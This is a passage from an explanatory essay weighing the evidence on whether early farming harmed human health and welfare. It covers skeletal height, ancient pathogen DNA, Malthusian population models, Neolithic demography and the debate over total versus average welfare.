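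Marciniak's team and Cox's 2025 team both found that farmers were shorter than foragers, but they disagree mainly about the size and cause of the difference. Part of the disagreement may come from which foragers they studied. Europeans had become much shorter long before farming. Men who lived more than 25,000 years ago averaged about 174 cm, while Mesolithic men averaged only about 164 cm. Eight of Marciniak's 23 foragers lived before the Mesolithic, which could make the later farmers look shorter. Diamond's figures for Greece and Turkey also start near the end of the Ice Age.

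Location could also matter. In the 2019 data, foragers were taller the further east they lived, by 0.36 cm per degree of longitude, or 0.20 cm without one unusual site. Foragers from ten degrees further east would be 2 to 3.6 cm taller, about as large as the difference in dispute. Marciniak and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for latitude and longitude, but this is a weak check because their sample had only 23 foragers.

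Polygenic scores also miss most of the genetic influence on height. Marciniak's scores explained about 8% of the variation among ancient people, and those in the 2025 study explained up to 10%. If, for example, farmers were 4 cm shorter than foragers, half because of genes and half because of harsher childhood conditions, a score that captured a quarter of the genetic difference would predict a gap of 0.5 cm. The other 3.5 cm would seem to come from childhood conditions, almost twice their real effect.

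Scores can also show genetic differences that do not exist. An older analysis, in *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, found a sharp drop in genetic height when farming arrived, but the 2019 study found none. Earlier studies also suggested that Neolithic people around the Mediterranean were genetically short. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues (2023), in *Socio-cultural practices affect sexual dimorphism in stature in Early Neolithic Europe*, think this was probably an error. If people in one region are taller because they eat better, variants that are common there can wrongly appear to increase height. Siblings share a family background, so comparing them largely avoids this problem. Scores based on sibling comparisons showed no difference between the regions.

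Ancestry is hard to adjust for in Europe because it changed at the same time as the way of life. Adjusting for it can remove some of the effect of farming, but not adjusting can make genetic differences look like effects of farming. A better test would compare foragers with farmers descended from them. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, cite research by Jay Stock and colleagues that comes close to this. It found that body size stayed stable where people domesticated their own plants and animals or took up farming gradually, but not where farming arrived suddenly. So some of the height loss in Europe may have come from migration or abrupt change, and may not be typical of places where farming began.

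Milk provides separate evidence that poor diets limited growth. In the 2025 study, ancient people with the genetic variant for digesting milk as adults were about 1.3 cm (0.20 standard deviations) taller than those without it. The variant has no such link with height today, probably because milk helped most when other food was scarce or poor. Stock and colleagues found that people became taller and heavier between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago in regions where the variant spread, according to Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size* (2023).

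### Differences between regions

Central and Southeast Europe have some of the clearest evidence of a decline. Macintosh and colleagues studied 407 adult skeletons dating from about 7100 BC to AD 850. Neolithic farmers were shorter and lighter than the foragers before them, and had shorter shins relative to their thighs, another sign of poor growth. Body size then recovered over thousands of years, especially among women in Central Europe.

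The foragers in this comparison were unusual, however. All 52 came from two sites three kilometres apart on the Danube in Serbia, where people were well fed, ate a lot of fish and lived in fairly permanent settlements. Most of the early farmers lived hundreds of kilometres away, in what are now Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and the farmers probably had different ancestry from the foragers.

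Comparing men with women avoids much of the ancestry problem, because brothers and sisters inherit their genes from the same parents. Cox and colleagues collected data on early farmers of the Linearbandkeramik culture, in Central Europe about 7,700 to 6,900 years ago. Women were unusually short compared with men, although their genetic scores for height were the same. Diet and skeletal marks suggested that both sexes faced similar hardship. The researchers think families made the hardship worse for girls by favouring boys, perhaps when sharing out food. The height difference is good evidence that childhood conditions limited women's growth, but favouritism towards boys is only one possible explanation.

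In Italy and the surrounding islands, people were getting shorter long before farming. Parkinson and colleagues estimated the heights of 361 people who lived over a span of 30,000 years. The decline became steeper around 9,000 years ago, but farming arrived only about 8,100 years ago. Height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago and then recovered. Farming may have worsened the decline, but it cannot have started it. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* also describes body size falling before farming in many regions.

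The bones show no sign of a sudden change in diet. Their carbon and nitrogen isotopes, which are forms of an element with different weights, vary with the kinds of food people eat. These changed little in this region when farming began, probably because the foragers had also eaten mostly food from the land. Isotopes cannot show whether people had enough calories or vitamins. The population grew quickly as farming arrived, and Parkinson and colleagues suggest that early farmers' bodies may have put more energy into fighting disease and having children, and less into growth.

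Arm bones from the same region show that between about 6,500 and 5,500 years ago, men's right and left arms differed much more in strength than women's did. The more even strength of women's arms is consistent with two-handed work such as processing food. The bones do not prove that women spent their days grinding grain, but Bowles's figures show how much time that task could take.

South Asia had one of the largest declines in height. Men there became about 9 cm shorter after people began producing food, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*, though the data are unevenly spread across places and periods.

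Mesopotamia provides evidence about farming societies but not about the transition itself. Shimakura's study of skeletons from the Hamrin Basin in Iraq includes no local foragers, so it cannot show whether farming made health worse. Eye-socket lesions affected 78% of people around 3000 BC and 65% around 2000 BC, compared with 47% in the Islamic period, which began in the seventh century AD. Enamel defects fell from 86% around 2000 BC to 52% in the Islamic period. The oldest period had an even higher rate of eye-socket lesions, 88%, but all of those skeletons were of children under seven. Children often have more of these lesions than adults, so this figure is not comparable with the later ones.

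### How strong the case for a general decline is

Skeletons provide good evidence that many early farmers had hard childhoods. Of the 18 Neolithic skulls that Marciniak and colleagues could check for enamel defects and both kinds of porous lesion, 14 had at least one. It is harder to show that foragers' children were better off, because only five foragers in that study had skulls complete enough for the same check.

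The marks also do not rise and fall together, as they might if they all measured general health. In the Bronze Age, 12 of 13 people had at least one mark, although average height had recovered. Relative to their expected heights, people with marks were only 0.9 cm shorter than people without them, a difference that could easily be chance. A rise in one kind of mark is therefore weak evidence of worse health overall.

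Height in Europe is more likely to have fallen by a few centimetres than by the 10 cm reported in some older studies, and genes probably explain part of the fall. The evidence for poorer growth is stronger for some groups, such as women in early Central European farming villages. But there are too many exceptions, and too many declines that began before farming, to conclude that health fell wherever people began to farm.

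The same evidence gives little support to the idea that farming made people healthier. Later advances did not reliably improve growth either. A study of 18,457 adults from 783 sites in Europe and Asia found that better technology was associated with denser populations but not with taller people, according to Anthropology.net's *Ancient Human Height Didn't Track Technology* (2026). Skeletons rarely show whether poor growth came from too little food, a poor diet or repeated infections.

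## How farming changed exposure to infection

Repeated infections can stunt even children who have enough to eat, and farming gave infections several new ways to spread. Many researchers think deaths from infectious disease rose as people took up farming and herding, a change they call the "first epidemiological transition". Until recently they had little direct evidence, because most infections leave no mark on bone. Geneticists can now look for the DNA of microbes in ancient teeth and bones.

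### New routes for infection

People who stay in one place live near their own waste, so gut microbes can pass from faeces into food and water. Mobile bands left their waste behind, but settled foragers had the same problem as farmers.

Lice also thrive in crowded houses. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (Sikora, Canteri and colleagues, 2025) reports 34 probable cases of louse-borne relapsing fever, which kills 10% to 40% of the people who catch it. The oldest case was in a farmer who lived in Denmark about 5,600 years ago.

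Grain stores feed rodents, and farmers attracted more kinds of rodent by clearing woodland. In *Neolithic Yersinia pestis infections in humans and a dog*, Susat, Haller-Caskie and colleagues (2024) note that open land in central and northern Europe drew species from the steppe, such as the European hamster. They suggest that dogs caught infected rodents and carried disease back to their owners.

Keeping livestock brought people into daily contact with animals that foragers had mainly hunted. Farmers could catch zoonoses, infections that pass from animals to people, while herding, butchering or eating their animals, as Runge, Light-Maka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA*. Trade then linked villages, so an infection that had run out of people to infect in one village could survive by spreading to another.

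### Why measles dies out in a band of fifty

Epidemiologists describe how easily an infection spreads by its basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. As people recover and become immune, the number falls:

R = s × R0

Here s is the share of the population that can still catch the infection. An outbreak shrinks once R is below 1. For measles, R0 is usually between 12 and 18, according to *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication*.

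An infection that spreads this fast soon runs out of people to infect. In *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, Conlan and Grenfell (2007) model measles with 8 days between catching the virus and becoming infectious, followed by 5 infectious days. Survivors are immune for life, so the virus must reach someone new within about 13 days of infecting each person.

If one member of an isolated band of 50 catches measles, nobody is immune, and R0 is 15, the first patient infects about 15 others, who infect the remaining 34. By about day 39 the last patient is no longer infectious. The virus can survive only by infecting a newborn, but at 40 births a year per thousand people, the band has only one birth every six months.

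Even if measles passed from one person to the next as slowly as possible, it would need 28 new people to infect each year (365 days ÷ 13 days per infection). A farming village of 500 would have only 20 births a year, so the virus would die out there too.

An infection that spreads in epidemics needs a far larger population to persist, because each epidemic infects many people at once and leaves few still susceptible. In the lull that follows, the last few cases can end by chance before enough children have been born to keep the infection going. The population needed to sustain an infection through these lulls is called its critical community size, which for measles in modern cities is between 250,000 and 500,000 people. In *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations*, Black (1966) studied 19 island communities and found breaks in transmission in all those with fewer than 500,000 people.

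Conlan and Grenfell calculated that birth rates as high as those of early farmers could halve the critical population size, which would still leave it above 100,000. Trade could join villages into a larger population, but only if infected people travelled often enough to reach a new village within the 13 days of their infection.

Measles probably did not exist when farming began. *Measles virus and rinderpest virus divergence dated to the sixth century BCE* (2020) dates the split between measles virus and rinderpest virus, a relative that infects cattle, to no earlier than about 2,500 years ago. Tournier (2020) points out in *Pandemic Legion History More Complex than Previously Thought* that smallpox also probably appeared long after the first farmers, and that tuberculosis and the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* infected people before farming.

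Some infections can last in a small band because they stay in the body. The chickenpox virus hides in nerve cells and can return decades later as shingles, so a grandmother can infect children born long after her illness, according to *Emergence of epidemic diseases*. Hepatitis B becomes chronic in more than 90% of people who catch it as infants, and the oldest known genomes of the virus come from foragers who lived around 10,000 BC, according to *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts*. Infections that people catch from animals can also keep returning, because animals carry them between human outbreaks.

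Small groups can still suffer badly when an infection arrives from outside. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, counted 117 epidemics in 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, and most were outbreaks of measles, influenza or malaria.

### When infections from animals appear in ancient DNA

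Sikora and colleagues searched for microbes in DNA from 1,313 people who lived in Eurasia over a span of 37,000 years. Researchers had sequenced this DNA to study the history of human populations, but the samples also contained fragments from bacteria, viruses and parasites. Sikora's team matched these fragments to known species and checked them for the chemical damage typical of old DNA.

Infections that pass from person to person appeared early. A forager who lived in Russia about 11,200 years ago had traces of diphtheria. But the earliest zoonoses (infections caught from animals) that researchers detected date from about 6,500 years ago. Detections became regular from about 6,000 years ago and were most frequent around 5,000 years ago, when herders from the steppe were spreading across Europe and Asia. One of the earliest cases was a forager in Denmark with a gut infection that people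 often catch from undercooked meat.

These dates are only weak evidence against the claim that farming brought disease at once. People in the Near East had domesticated sheep and goats by about 11,000 years ago, some 4,500 years before the first zoonosis in the study. But the rise around 6,000 years ago coincides with a change in the people sampled, from mostly foragers to mostly farmers and herders. Farming reached southern Scandinavia only about 6,000 years ago. Some of the apparent delay may therefore reflect when farming reached the places sampled.

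Livestock carried at least one zoonosis before 6,500 years ago. Runge and colleagues cite the genome of a brucellosis bacterium recovered from a sheep that lived 8,000 years ago. Sikora and colleagues could not reliably identify brucellosis in their human samples, but they accept that people probably caught zoonoses before 6,500 years ago. Eske Willerslev, who led their study, said in a University of Cambridge statement that the new era of disease began "at least" that long ago.

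Ancient DNA works best for detecting infections that put many microbes in the blood shortly before death. It usually misses tuberculosis, whose bacteria are often scarce in the blood, and gut infections, which rarely spread to the blood. The study also had no data on viruses that store their genes as RNA, including measles and influenza.

Detecting plague also depends on whether the sample is tooth or bone. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) cites tests on known plague victims that found the bacterium in 37% of teeth but only 5.7% of bones. In Sikora's study, 86% of the samples came from the dense bone around the inner ear, so the study probably missed most infections.

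### Few infections in early German farmers

Central Europe is a better test of early farming, because farmers from Anatolia had settled there by about 7,500 years ago. da Silva, Özer and colleagues (2025), in *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities*, screened 175 people from six sites in Germany. Of these, 126 were early farmers who lived between about 7,000 and 6,500 years ago. One of them had hepatitis B and another had parvovirus B19, a common human virus. The researchers found no infections in the other 173 people.

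This result is evidence against frequent plague among early farmers, but its strength depends on the mix of teeth and inner-ear bones sampled. Suppose 5% of the early farmers had died of plague, and the tests worked as well as they did on the known victims. The chance of finding no plague in the 126 samples would then be about 10% if all were teeth and about 70% if all were inner-ear bones. Preservation was also poor. Only 49 of the 126 samples had enough human DNA to study ancestry, so traces of microbes may have decayed as well.

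Da Silva and colleagues also studied HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise microbes. The farmers had less variety than modern Europeans in three of the six genes studied, and a few variants stayed very common for two thousand years. Under heavy infection, microbes should evolve to evade the most common variants, so the researchers suggest that farmers faced relatively few infections throughout the Neolithic. This evidence is indirect because ancestry also affects HLA variety, which increased when farmers had children with local foragers, whatever diseases were present.

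### Plague and the decline in Scandinavia

The population of northern Europe seems to have fallen between about 5,300 and 4,900 years ago. Far fewer human remains date from this period, and people stopped building large stone tombs. Some archaeologists blame a crisis in farming, and others blame plague.

Seersholm and colleagues studied DNA from 108 people buried in Scandinavia, most of them in Falbygden in western Sweden, and found plague bacteria in 18 (17%). They also reconstructed six generations of one family and identified three separate arrivals of plague within about 120 years. One strain appeared only in the last two generations of one branch of the family, and the researchers think it may have wiped that branch out.

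Evidence from the same tombs casts doubt on whether plague caused the decline. Somebody survived to bury the dead, and the ages at death do not suggest a catastrophe. A later form of plague was also widespread for more than 2,000 years without markedly affecting the size of Bronze Age populations. Seersholm and colleagues conclude only that plague could have contributed to the decline.

Susat and colleagues found much less plague in Germany during the same period. Only two of 133 people from Warburg had it, and an earlier study had found no infections in 42 people from a similar grave elsewhere. The two Warburg cases involved different strains and were probably about 200 years apart, so they did not belong to one outbreak. Susat and colleagues think plague often entered settlements without spreading far. But about three-quarters of the Scandinavian samples were teeth, while the German samples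 included inner-ear bones, so some of the difference may come from which remains were tested.

Foragers caught plague as well. On the Swedish island of Gotland, farmers lived alongside foragers who hunted and fished at sea. In *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers*, Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues (2026) tested 11 people from a farmers' tomb and 21 foragers. They identified plague in an early farmer, in a forager and in a man buried in the farmers' tomb many centuries later. The forager's strain was closest to one from a forager in Latvia, so there is no sign that he caught it from the island's farmers. However, the researchers recovered very little plague DNA, and the farmer died at least 200 years before the forager. One clear case in each group is too few to compare the groups' risks.

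The deadliest early outbreaks known so far struck foragers near Lake Baikal in Siberia about 5,500 years ago. In *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago*, Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues (2026) found plague in 18 of 46 people (39%) from four cemeteries. At the two cemeteries with several cases, unusually many of the dead were children, especially aged about 8 to 11. Relatives shared graves, and the first outbreak lasted less than a generation. The foragers probably caught the disease from marmots, and it then seems to have spread from person to person.

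The Baikal deaths make it more plausible that plague killed many people in Scandinavia, because they show that early strains could be lethal. They also show that plague did not depend on farms, livestock or dense villages, so farmers were not the only people it harmed. The Scandinavian tombs lack comparable evidence of mass death. Plague probably killed some of the people buried in them, but the case that it caused the wider decline remains weak.

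### Which generations bore the cost

The table counts from the first domestic sheep and goats in the Near East, about 11,000 years ago, at 25 years to a generation.

| Evidence | Years ago | Generations after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Brucellosis in a sheep (Runge and colleagues) | 8,000 | 120 |
| First zoonoses in human DNA (Sikora and colleagues) | 6,500 | 180 |
| Peak in zoonoses (Sikora and colleagues) | 5,000 | 240 |
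| Earliest likely date for measles | 2,500 | 340 |

The first three dates depend on which remains survived and which of them researchers tested, so the infections could have begun earlier. The gap before measles is more certain, because the virus also needed populations far larger than any early village.

The first farmers most likely suffered from gut infections and parasites, which can spread wherever people live close together and near their waste. Ancient DNA is a poor way to detect these infections, so it cannot rule out a rise in disease as soon as farming began. Such infections could help explain the signs of hardship in childhood on some early farmers' skeletons. In the Americas, people grew crops thousands of years before they kept domestic animals, so new infections among the first farmers there cannot have come mainly from livestock.

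Infections from herd animals probably did more harm to people who lived thousands of years after farming began, including the steppe herders, than to the first farmers, and measles harmed people in the age of cities. The first people to sow cereals could not have foreseen either. Diamond's argument about crowding and epidemics therefore applies better to their distant descendants than to the people who made the supposed mistake.

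## How population growth absorbed the extra food

Farmers got far more food from each hectare than foragers did, but their skeletons show little sign that they were better fed. The usual explanation is that the population grew until each person had no more food than before. Economists call this the Malthusian mechanism, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. On its own, it would have returned people to foragers' living standards, so a welfare trap requires some further change.

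### Why better technology did not raise incomes for long

The mechanism depends on two assumptions. People with more food have more surviving children, and on a fixed area of land each extra worker adds less food than the one before. Economists often write this as four equations, as in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870. In simplified form they are:

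- Income per person: w = A − βp
- Birth rate: b = c₁ + γw
- Death rate: d = c₂ − δw
- Next year's population: p + b − d

Here A is the level of technology and p is the population. The positive numbers β, γ and δ measure how strongly income responds to population, and births and deaths to income. The numbers c₁ and c₂ set the general level of births and deaths. (In the full version, w and p are logarithms.)

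Suppose a better crop raises A. Income rises at first, so births go up and deaths go down. The population grows, each person has less land to work, and income falls again. Growth stops only when births equal deaths, which means that c₁ + γw = c₂ − δw, or:

w = (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (γ + δ)

A does not appear in this result, so better technology increases the population but has no effect on long-run income per person.

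Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, reach the same conclusion from the choices of parents, who in their model spend a fixed share of income on children. Long-run income then equals the cost of raising a child divided by that share. If a child costs 2 units of food and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, long-run income is 10 units, which pays for exactly one surviving child per adult. (Each child in the model has a single parent.)

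Ashraf and Galor also tested the model on data from AD 1 to 1500. They measured how long ago most people in each country's present territory began to live by farming, because places that farmed earlier tended to have better technology later. Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming went with a population about 1.1% denser in 1500. The effect on income per person was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

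The evidence on population is stronger than the evidence on income. Historical income figures exist for far fewer countries, and they are estimates by the economist Angus Maddison. If Maddison had filled gaps by assuming that incomes stagnated, the test would be circular. Maddison denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor found similar results when they allowed for the possibility. They also mainly compared farming societies with each other, so their results cannot show whether the first farmers were richer or poorer than foragers.

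### What could have left people worse off

Income can fall when children become cheaper to raise. Children who do the farm work Childe described pay for part of their keep. If the cost of a child in the example falls from 2 units to 1.6, adults with an income of 10 can raise 1.25 children each, and the population grows until income has fallen to 8. Income also falls to 8 if a child still costs 2 units but parents' tastes change and they spend a quarter of their income on children.

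Guzmán and Weisdorf (2010), in *The Neolithic Revolution from a price-theoretic perspective*, built a model of this kind. In the model, farming attracts people because it makes adults and children more productive, and the first farmers gain. Population growth then outweighs the gain, leaving later generations worse off than their foraging ancestors. In an earlier version, Guzmán and Weisdorf (2009) attributed the loss to the higher productivity of child labour. They designed the model to explain why early farmers ate worse and worked longer, a pattern that is only partly established. The model shows how farming could have left people worse off, but it is not evidence that it did.

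Shorter gaps between births also lower long-run income, because they raise c₁. Disease raises c₂, which keeps the population smaller and leaves more food for each survivor. Ashraf and Galor's model gives the same result for the Black Death, which raised incomes until the population recovered.

An example with invented numbers shows how these changes combine. Suppose foragers have 40 births and 40 deaths a year per 1,000 people. When population size is constant, life expectancy at birth is 1,000 divided by the yearly births per 1,000 people, so here it is 1,000 / 40, or 25 years. Page and French, in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography*, report a median of 25.9 years for recent foraging groups. The figure is this low mainly because only about half of the children reach 15. Suppose also that 10% more food per person adds 2 births and prevents 2 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Shorter birth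 intervals then add 8 births at any given level of food, and crowding adds 8 deaths.

| What farming changes | Food per person (foragers = 100) | Births and deaths per 1,000 | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 100 | 40 | 25.0 years |
| Output and birth intervals | 80 | 44 | 22.7 years |
| Output and disease | 120 | 44 | 22.7 years |
| All three | 100 | 48 | 20.8 years |

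In the last row, people eat exactly as much as foragers did but live about four years less on average, and women have more children and lose more of them. So evidence that early farmers ate as well as foragers would not show that they were as well off.

A community could in principle have avoided this by having fewer children, but it would then have risked being outnumbered by its neighbours. Each family also had a reason to have more children, since it gained from their work while everyone shared the harm from crowded land.

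### Births and deaths among early farmers

Researchers infer from cemeteries that births rose around the start of farming and that a rise in deaths followed. They call this the Neolithic demographic transition. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel developed the idea using skeletons from 200 cemeteries. He calculated what share of the people who died at 5 or older had died before 20. A growing population has many children for each adult, so more of its dead are young. A high share can therefore reflect many births rather than poor health.

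Bocquet-Appel found a fairly abrupt rise in births after people took up farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an estimated increase from 4.5 to 10 births per woman in the Levant, in the eastern Mediterranean. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* summarises Bocquet-Appel's theory that settled life and starchy food raised fertility, and the population grew by 1% to 2% a year. Deaths then caught up, especially among infants, because of new infections, contaminated water, poorer diets and less breastfeeding.

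*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the European cemeteries and again found faster population growth after farming arrived. The results matched a separate measure of population based on radiocarbon dates, so the rise is unlikely to be just an accident of which skeletons survived.

The cemetery measure has a serious weakness, however, because it cannot distinguish a rise in births from a rise in deaths. An epidemic that killed many older children would raise it even if women had no more babies than before. The plague cemeteries near Lake Baikal contain many older children, so the measure would misleadingly suggest a rise in births there.

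Ten births per woman is also hard to believe as a lasting average. A population stays the same size when about two children per woman survive to become parents. With 4.5 births, a little over half of the children must die before then, and with ten births, eight must die. Guzmán and Weisdorf assume instead that fertility eventually fell back to its original level. If it did, later farmers suffered mainly from hunger and work, whereas if deaths rose to match births, they suffered by losing more of their children.

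Researchers can observe births and deaths together in living populations. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, studied the Agta of the Philippines, whose camps range from mobile to permanent. The researchers tested the blood of 345 people. Viral and worm infections were more common in settled camps, and more children died there. But settled women had so many more births that they still had more surviving children than mobile women.

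*Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 7.7 births for settled Agta mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. If 70% of the mobile mothers' children survived, those mothers would raise 4.62 children on average. Settled mothers would raise the same number if 60% survived, so child mortality could rise from 30% to 40% before they raised fewer children than mobile mothers. The gap in births is uncertain, because the paper also gives 7.7 as the average for all Agta women, which is possible only if nearly all of them were settled.

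The Agta study is the best direct evidence that settling can make a population both sicker and faster-growing. But it covers one group of about 1,000 people, and Page and French warn that chance events can strongly affect birth and death rates in groups of that size. Agta women have births 2.7 years apart on average, closer to the two years Diamond gave for farmers than to the four he gave for foragers, so wide birth spacing is not universal among foragers.

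A much larger comparison, *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024), had mixed results. It covered 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Estimated births per woman were 4.6 in foraging societies, 5.6 in those with simple farming and 4.1 in those with intensive farming, but these estimates were too uncertain to show a clear difference between the groups. Individual women who farmed more did have more children. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of a woman's activity spent on farming was associated with 0.33 more births.

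The comparison of individuals is probably the better guide to the Neolithic, because schooling and wage work strongly reduce births today and can hide the effect of farming when researchers compare whole societies. However, the effect was small and did not appear everywhere. This is some evidence that farming raised fertility, but not that fertility doubled.

### How fast populations grew

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, challenge the idea that farming sped up population growth at all. Larger populations leave more datable material, so the number of radiocarbon dates from a period roughly indicates population size. The researchers used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, this population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, a rate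 that doubles a population in about 1,700 years. European populations that farmed, or were taking up farming, grew at about the same rate.

Such slow growth requires births and deaths to be almost equal. Using death rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculated that 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year. At 4.15 births, the rate would double. With 25-year generations, two extra births per woman and no extra deaths would produce growth of about 1.6% a year, which is within Bocquet-Appel's range. But even at 1% a year, a population would multiply about 21,000 times in a thousand years. If farming did raise births by that much, deaths must have risen to match, or births fallen again, within a few centuries.

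Long-run averages can hide such booms. In the data from Wyoming and Colorado, the population sometimes grew or declined over a century at more than ten times the long-run average rate. In Kyushu, Japan, the growth rate changed considerably about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. Parkinson and colleagues found that the population of Italy and the surrounding islands rose for about 600 years after farming arrived, then declined for a thousand years. They also cite genetic research that found a fivefold increase in population growth after farming began in Europe, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but Zahid and colleagues consider the genetic evidence contradictory.

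Farming could have raised the population even if growth rates were similar. In the Malthusian model, better technology lets a population reach a higher level before it stops growing, but speeds up growth only temporarily. Figures for southeastern Europe fit this pattern of slower growth. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* puts the density of farmers there at 0.5 people per square kilometre in 6500 BC and 1.0 to 1.3 by 4500 BC, or growth of 0.035% to 0.05% a year. These rates exclude growth from farmers moving onto new land.

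### Whether people had generations of plenty first

Diamond thought the first farmers enjoyed a short period of plenty. If farming raised carrying capacity, the number of people the land can support, tenfold, a population growing at 0.1% a year would take about 2,300 years, or more than 90 generations, to reach the new limit. At 0.04% a year, it would take about 5,800 years, or more than 230 generations. These times are the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) divided by the growth rate.

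If people had had plenty of food for thousands of years, their numbers should have grown much faster than they did. In Ashraf and Galor's model, the number of surviving children per adult equals current income divided by long-run income. A population that grows by 28% in a generation therefore has an income 28% above the long-run level. The table applies this rule to different growth rates, assuming 25-year generations.

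| Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Income above long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 years | 28% |
| 0.1% | 2,300 years | 2.5% |
| 0.04% | 5,800 years | 1% |

On these figures, people could have had a large gain for a few generations or a tiny one for thousands of years, but not a large gain that lasted thousands of years. The gains would be larger if births responded less strongly to income. Disease could also have kept population growth slow while food was plentiful, leaving people well fed but often ill.

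Where farming developed gradually, the population is more likely to have grown slowly, with little food to spare. Domestication was slow in these places, so carrying capacity probably rose slowly too, and the population could keep up. Population growth may also have led people to improve their farming methods. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits the economist Ester Boserup with establishing this effect. Ashraf and Galor note that this feedback does not change the long-run result, because population growth still absorbs the gain from each improvement.

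A generation or two of plenty is more plausible for migrants who brought developed crops to thinly populated land. Such a period could have ended suddenly. *The Invisible Cliff* models a farming society that reaches the Malthusian limit abruptly, so parents might have had little warning of the food shortages their grandchildren would face.

However, the skeletons from Italy and the surrounding islands show that average height fell during the boom and kept falling for the thousand years in which the population shrank. In the simplest version of the model, a shrinking population should have left more food for each survivor and helped children grow. Worsening harvests would explain both the falling population and the poor growth. Disease could also explain both, if it stunted the children who survived it.

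### Total and average welfare

If farming eventually supported ten times as many people, each with 80% of a forager's welfare, total welfare would be eight times as high but average welfare would be a fifth lower. Whether this would be progress depends on whether total or average welfare is what matters.

The case for counting total welfare is that a life worth living is good for the person who lives it, so more such lives make the world better. The Freethought Blogs post *Agriculture was a mistake* makes a related reply to Diamond, that about 7 billion people would not exist without farming. It also objects that Diamond never defined a "mistake", and it regards the growth in numbers as an evolutionary success. But the post relies heavily on the benefits of modern medicine and hygiene, which cannot show that Neolithic lives were good, and it accepts that farming did not make childhood safer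 at first.

If only total welfare counts, ten times as many people, each with 11% of the earlier welfare, would be an improvement, because the total would rise by a tenth. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for the extreme form of this result, in which a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well.

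Total welfare also depends on how bad a life must be before it is no longer worth living. Suppose foragers have 10 units of food, farmers have 8, and life is worth living only above 7. Foragers are then 3 units above the threshold and farmers are 1 unit above it, so a farmer has 80% of a forager's food but only a third of the welfare. Ten times as many people would have about 3.3 times the total welfare, rather than the eight times they would have if welfare were proportional to food. If farmers had only 6 units, each extra life would lower the total.

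The case for using average welfare is that it describes the life a typical person could expect, and that a larger population does not make up for anyone's hunger or illness. But by this measure, the birth of a person slightly less well off than average is a loss, even if that person is glad to be alive and nobody else suffers. The average also depends on who is counted. Children who died young weigh much more in an average over everyone ever born than in an average over the people alive at one time, so if births and child deaths both rose, farming looks worse by the first average than by the second.

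Most later farmers would never have existed in a world of foragers, so farming did not deprive them of better lives. That is a good reason to doubt that it harmed them. But typical farmers could still have had worse lives than typical foragers, and the idea of a welfare trap depends on that comparison. Someone who counts total welfare could accept that farming was a trap in this sense and still think it made the world better.

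## How farming spread through competition between groups

Farming began in perhaps a dozen places and spread from them to most of the world's good farmland. Because farmers could feed more people on the same land, they could gain territory even if each farmer was worse off than a forager. Three processes could have brought farming to a new region:

- **Replacement:** farmers moved in, and their descendants outnumbered, displaced or killed the local foragers.
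- **Forced adoption:** foragers took up farming because farming neighbours had occupied their land, reduced their game or threatened them.
- **Preferred adoption:** foragers took up farming because they expected a better life from it.

A way of life that nobody prefers can spread if groups that practice it replace other groups or force them to adopt it. When people adopt a way of life because they prefer it, their welfare can fall only if they misjudge the change or if population growth later absorbs the benefit.

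### Replacement and adoption in ancient DNA

Europe's first farmers and its foragers were genetically distinct, so geneticists can estimate how much of a person's ancestry came from each. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) used DNA from 618 Neolithic Europeans to estimate that more than 75% of Neolithic ancestry across Europe came from farmers with roots in Anatolia. The share fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from where the expansion began, because farmers mixed with some foragers as they spread.

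Europe's earliest farmers had mixed least with foragers. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* cites estimates of over 95% Anatolian ancestry for early farmers in Spain. Da Silva and colleagues found 6% forager ancestry in early farmers in Germany but 35% in farmers who lived there about 5,500 to 4,800 years ago, an unusually high share even for that period. Most of this mixing happened at least a thousand years after farmers arrived, and more of it came through forager men than forager women.

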